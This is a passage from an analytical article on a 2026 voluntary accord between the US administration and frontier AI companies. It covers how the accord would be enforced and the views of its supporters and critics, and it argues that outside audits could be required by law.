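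Larkfield would face no penalty if it missed the deadlines altogether, because the commitments are voluntary. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The government can still pressure a company in other ways, as it had in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. But those powers are not tied to the accord, so a company cannot know whether missing a deadline would have any consequence.

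State law may matter more. California's attorney general was already treating OpenAI's public assurances about safety as statements that could mislead people. If a company publicly agrees to hire an auditor by a given date and then doesn't, that promise is another such statement. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The omission may mean little, because one of the Force's vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the commission in January 2025.

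### What supporters and critics made of it

The administration presented the accord as a better approach than regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump compared the document to a constitution. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

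Some of the companies' leaders were more modest about the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and would not be the only thing the companies ever did, according to Duball. Amodei also called it only "a start", and said that AI had "very real risks" and that ways to address them were "still under discussion".

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord aimed to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. He pointed out that companies also innovate in making their models safer. That second point is a reasonable argument against fixing detailed technical rules too early, but a weaker one against requiring audits, which leave companies free to choose their own methods.

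Writing for the Cato Institute, which generally prefers self-regulation, Londoño (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He said it charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He had earlier worried that Trump's June order gave officials too much discretion over companies they were fighting with. The accord gives officials no new powers, which makes it easier for libertarians to support but also harder to enforce.

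Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was among the experts who doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much. He said it was crucial that the leading developers' intentions match the American public's interests, and warned that incidents like the summer's hacks would have greater consequences as models improved. Outside auditing is the part of the accord that best addresses his concern, because it does not depend entirely on the developers' good intentions. But the companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them, so a strict auditor risks losing the work.

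Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the voluntary approach. He told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Little in the accord's text answers his point about the race. Careful monitoring takes time, and a company that fears falling behind has a reason to do less of it. A law could require the same monitoring from every developer, whereas Microsoft, Amazon and any new competitor can stay out of the accord.

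In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported the first voluntary commitments and expressed hope that they would lead to binding rules. Three years later, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier model safety.

Trump and Johnson each replied to the demand for legislation. Trump said that the models were very complex and that it was very hard for someone to come in and examine them. That is a good reason to use specialists, and the accord already relies on outside auditors to assess a company's controls. If they can do this for a company's board, they could also do it under a law.

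Johnson said that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on the technology, and that consensus was "elusive". The lack of consensus is an obstacle, but his point about obsolescence applies mainly to rules about particular models or tests, which can become outdated within a year. It applies much less to the four layers, because a requirement to hire an auditor and report to the board does not depend on how a model works. An earlier version of California's frontier bill would have required yearly outside audits.
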